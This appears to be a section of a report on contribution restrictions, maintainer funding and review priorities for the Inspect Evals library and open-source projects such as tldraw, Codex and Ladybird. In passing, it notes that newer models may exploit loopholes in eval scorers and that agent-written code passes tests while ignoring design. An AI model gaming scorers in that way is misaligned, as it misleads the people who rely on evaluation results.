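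It isn't clear how many users will read these labels. Staff at government institutes have a reason to, since some were already running their own quality checks. Someone who only wants a number for a comparison has less reason. A single score is easier to read than a checklist but can mislead, because an eval that passes nine of ten checks looks good even if the failed check was whether the scorer accepts correct answers. A more useful label would state who read the transcripts, which models produced them and when, since newer models may exploit new loopholes.

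### Pre-approved contributors

The May change applied only to new evals. In a contribution guide written later, Inspect Evals still welcomed bug fixes and updates to existing evals from anyone. The maintainers had closed that route by 25 September, when they released Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026) with a notice in its description that the project accepts pull requests only from pre-approved contributors. The notice was still in the description of Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released on 23 November.

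Anyone else who finds a fault has to open an issue and upload logs that demonstrate it. The maintainers use the logs to judge how serious the fault is and what caused it. This should save them time, because logs record what the model, the tools and the scorer did, while a written description may leave out important details.

The requirement suits reports of crashes better than reports of errors in an answer key. A biologist who spots such an error while reading a dataset has no log to upload and may not know how to run the eval. If the maintainers apply the rule strictly, they could lose reports from the experts they most lack.

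The project also gives up finished fixes from strangers. One outsider, Duong, contributed 25 merged pull requests. Someone with that record would probably get approval today, but they would have needed approval before submitting their first pull request, before they had built that record.

Repairs have continued under the new rule. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit that now maintains the library, took it from version 0.22 to 0.30 in 59 days. In that time, almost all evals became usable on Python 3.14, which the September version didn't support. This shows that the maintainers are active, but not whether they find as many defects as they did with open contributions.

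### tldraw, Codex and Ladybird

Several well-known software projects had already restricted outside contributions by then. tldraw, which makes drawing software, began automatically closing outsiders' pull requests in January 2026. *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* (Shigeoka, 2026) explains that tldraw was partly responsible for the poor submissions it received. Its founder, Steve Ruiz, had used an AI command to turn small oddities in the software into issues. Outsiders then gave these issues to their own AI agents, which wrote code for problems that nobody had thought through. The code passed automated tests but ignored the software's design. Ruiz described the policy as a temporary measure until GitHub offered better tools.

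Twelve days after tldraw, OpenAI began accepting contributions to Codex, its coding agent, only by invitation. It closes uninvited pull requests without review. OpenAI argued that AI had made code easy to write, but people still had to review, fix and integrate it. It also argued that outsiders didn't know the project's architecture or plans. Some outsiders now describe an improvement in an issue and link to working code in their own copy of the repository, so the maintainers can use the idea without reviewing a pull request.

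*Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) points out that AI isn't always the only reason for such restrictions. Ladybird, a web browser in development with more than 1,200 past contributors, stopped accepting public pull requests in June. Its founder said that a large patch is no longer strong evidence of effort or good faith. He also worried about attackers who patiently earn maintainers' trust, because they may need only one well-hidden vulnerability in a browser.

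GitHub made these restrictions easier to enforce. In February, it added one setting that turns pull requests off and another that lets only collaborators (people who can change the code) open them. Turning pull requests off also hides the existing ones, according to GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026). In an eval library, that would hide past discussions of why a scorer works as it does, so limiting pull requests to collaborators is the better choice. In June, GitHub added the same restriction for new issues, as Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) reports. An eval project that used it would lose most outside reports of defects.

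Few projects have formal rules on AI, and most of those rules are new. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) reports 92 dedicated AI policies among the 10,000 most popular projects on GitHub, 84 of them created in 2026.

In *Open Source Stewardship Communities*, Robles and German (2026) offer an explanation for projects such as Codex and Ladybird, whose maintainers use AI heavily. A maintainer who understands a problem can have an agent write the code in less time than it takes to review a stranger's version. Outside code then becomes much less valuable, however good it is, but information about problems remains as useful as before. Robles and German call the result a stewardship community, in which a small core writes the code and everyone else contributes reports, requirements and discussion.

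This argument holds for many repairs to evals. Once someone has shown that a scorer rejects correct answers, a maintainer with an agent can probably fix the scorer within minutes. The argument holds less well for a disputed virology question, where the slow part is deciding on the right answer.

### Vouching for people

Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, built a less drastic system called Vouch. Under Ghostty's rules, newcomers can submit pull requests only after a maintainer has vouched for them, but they don't need new approval for each change. A project can also "denounce" people, which blocks them, and each project sets its own criteria (Willison, 2026, *Vouch*). Projects can combine their lists, so someone trusted by one project may not have to start again at the next, according to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source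 Ecosystem*.

Blocking people after a bad submission would prevent far fewer bad submissions than requiring approval beforehand. Raskin and colleagues collected data on 1,786 pull requests marked as AI slop, which came from 1,074 people, with a median of one each. If every project had shared a single blocklist and added each person immediately after their first such pull request, they would have prevented at most 712 of them, or 40%. Relying on contributors to disclose their use of AI wouldn't have caught many either, since they disclosed it in only 14% of cases.

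Requiring approval stops nearly all unwanted submissions, but it also stops good ones from people nobody in the project knows. Robles and German warn that maintainers may tend to approve people like themselves. For an eval library run by software engineers, this could mean more engineers and few biologists. A shared list is also weak for evals because a project that vouches for someone's code has no reason to know whether they can judge a chemistry question.

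Afroz and colleagues asked 229 open source practitioners how likely they were to adopt various measures. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" for some of these measures, along with a drawback of using each one for evals.

| Measure | Likely to adopt | Drawback for evals |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter automated tests before review | 73% | A faulty scorer can pass them |
| Closing submissions with obvious warning signs | 71% | Some large but useful changes are lost |
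| Asking contributors to show they understand their work | 67% | Someone has to judge the answers |
| Requiring disclosure of AI use | 63% | It depends on honesty |
| AI reviewers as a first filter | 48% | They lack context and raise false alarms |
| Endorsement or proof of identity | 39% | Experts without contacts may stay away |
| Sharing triage among more people | 34% | It needs more competent volunteers |

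The least popular measure is the only one in the table that adds human reviewers. Afroz and colleagues explain that it depends on finding people with the time, expertise and willingness to do triage.

Giving more people authority also requires trust. Jazzband, a group that maintained 84 Python projects, shared the right to change the code among its members. In March 2026 it announced that it would close because it considered this arrangement untenable amid AI-generated spam.

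### Recruitment and defects

There is little evidence yet on how these restrictions affect defects. Robles and German think the consequences for a project's supply of maintainers may take years to appear. Suppose a project has six reviewers, loses one a year and used to recruit one a year from its contributors. If it closes to outsiders, it will have five reviewers after one year, with fewer submissions to read, and three after three years. The decision will look good as long as it saves more reviewing time than the project loses through these departures.

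Some data on recruitment come from "good first issues", tasks that maintainers set aside for beginners. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (2026) followed popular projects over four years and found that the merge rate for newcomers' pull requests on these tasks fell from 61.9% to 42.2%. In the fourth year, projects also labelled a much smaller share of their issues as suitable for beginners. Newcomers still took on about 27% of the tasks available, so their interest didn't seem to have faded.

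Restrictions can explain part of this decline. Godot labelled no beginner tasks for 17 months, and during that time it updated its contribution guidelines to reduce spam. Next.js, a framework for building websites, cut back without visibly changing its rules. Worse submissions and stricter reviewers would both lower the share of submissions merged, and the study can't show how many of the people turned away would have become maintainers.

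Open AI safety projects may lose more from closing to outside contributors than a program such as Ghostty would. Inspect Evals' main senior engineer in 2025 had joined as a volunteer. A project that recruited only through its maintainers' contacts could still have found him, but would have had less of his work to judge him by.

### What money has bought

Paying reviewers adds hours without opening the project to everyone. Arcadia Impact delivered about £110,000 worth of work on Inspect Evals between its first contract with UK AISI in January 2025 and that autumn. It then raised another $50,000 to increase staffing from 1.2 to about 3.0 full-time people for three months. At 37.5 hours a week per person, the increase is roughly 880 hours, or about $57 an hour.

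At that price, a ten-hour check of each of 120 evals would cost about $68,000. This is a low estimate for agent evals, because it leaves out the cost of running models and ten hours isn't enough to read many long transcripts. It also assumes that software engineers can do the work, but checking a biosecurity eval requires a specialist, who may charge far more. Still, the sum is small by grant-makers' standards. Open Philanthropy expected typical grants of $200,000 to $5 million over six months to two years in its call for projects to improve capability evaluations, so a grant at the bottom of that range could pay for the check almost three times.

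A small grant can also buy a lot of maintenance from the right person. Duong had planned to work on Inspect for only two months, and half of the 56 pull requests he had merged were in the underlying framework, which every eval in the library uses. But a funder can't count on anyone continuing to work unpaid.

Who pays affects what gets checked. A government institute can pay to fix the evals it runs but has less reason to pay for fixes to others. It may also cut a contract when its budget falls, as UK AISI did in 2025. Philanthropists can support work that has no obvious customer.

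Some open source funders have a wider remit. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency and Alpha-Omega, a security project at the Linux Foundation, pay for work on software that many others depend on. An eval with a few dozen important users could have trouble qualifying if a fund ranks projects by how many others depend on them. Some individuals also donate. *Pledging Another $400,000 to the Zig Software Foundation* (Hashimoto, 2026) announces a pledge that brings the Hashimoto family's total to $700,000 for the foundation behind the Zig programming language. Hashimoto praises how Zig attracts and develops contributors, and its ban on AI-written contributions. His money therefore supports a project that still invests in newcomers, a part of maintenance that closed projects give up.

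Evidence that paid maintainers do more checking is limited. Tidelift's survey linked pay to having a co-maintainer but couldn't show that pay was the cause. In autumn 2025, the maintainers of Inspect Evals had 1.2 full-time staff and said they had no capacity for proactive quality work. By April 2026, after the extra funding, they required a quality report and a transcript analysis for every new eval. Paid staff may have raised the standard, but AI agents had also made such reports easier to produce, and contributors did much of the additional work. The maintainers stopped enforcing the requirement a month later.

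Funders could get better evidence by choosing at random which of several similar applicants to fund. They could then plant known defects in a copy of each project's evals and compare how many the funded and unfunded teams catch.

### Reviewing the most important evals

A project that can't check everything properly could concentrate on the evals that affect the most serious decisions, because a short check is unlikely to find a given defect. Suppose reviewers have 200 hours a quarter for a library of 120 evals, and each hour spent checking an eval has a 5% chance of revealing a particular defect. If they spread the time evenly, each eval gets 1 hour and 40 minutes, which gives them an 8% chance of finding the defect. If they spend 20 hours on each of ten evals, the chance for those ten is 64%.

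If the ten evals account for 80% of high-stakes uses, concentrating review on them raises the chance that reviewers catch a defect affecting such a use from 8% to about 51%. If high-stakes uses are spread evenly over the library, concentrating review lowers that chance to about 5%. The two approaches break even when the ten evals account for about 13% of high-stakes uses. The actual share is probably much higher, since institutes tend to reuse familiar evals to compare models. A maintainer would have to ask users which evals inform their decisions, because a student's project and a pre-release test look the same in download counts.

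The objection is that this policy directs review toward risks people already know how to measure, because important decisions depend on existing tests. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the US government to evaluate leading models' cyber capabilities before release, with up to 30 days of early access, so reviewers have an obvious reason to prioritize cyber evals. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, argues that government testing teams are small and need to test for "the right risks, not just the obvious ones". A 30-day window leaves them little time to build and review a test for a risk that nobody had prepared for.

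An older Inspect Evals contribution guide gave priority to evals that were well established in research and came from a credible organisation. The maintainers also expected published results for at least one leading model, so that they could compare scores. They could make an exception for a strong strategic need. These standards were sensible, but such standards can easily favour familiar risks, because a test for a newly discovered risk would often have neither citations nor earlier results.

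The register no longer requires these things, so such a test can now get listed quickly, but a listing doesn't make it trustworthy. A project could combine open listing with concentrated review and reserve part of the review time for new risks. If it set aside 40 of the 200 hours, reviewers could give two new evals 20 hours each every quarter. That would leave time for eight familiar evals instead of ten, and someone would have to choose the two new ones before anyone knew whether they mattered.
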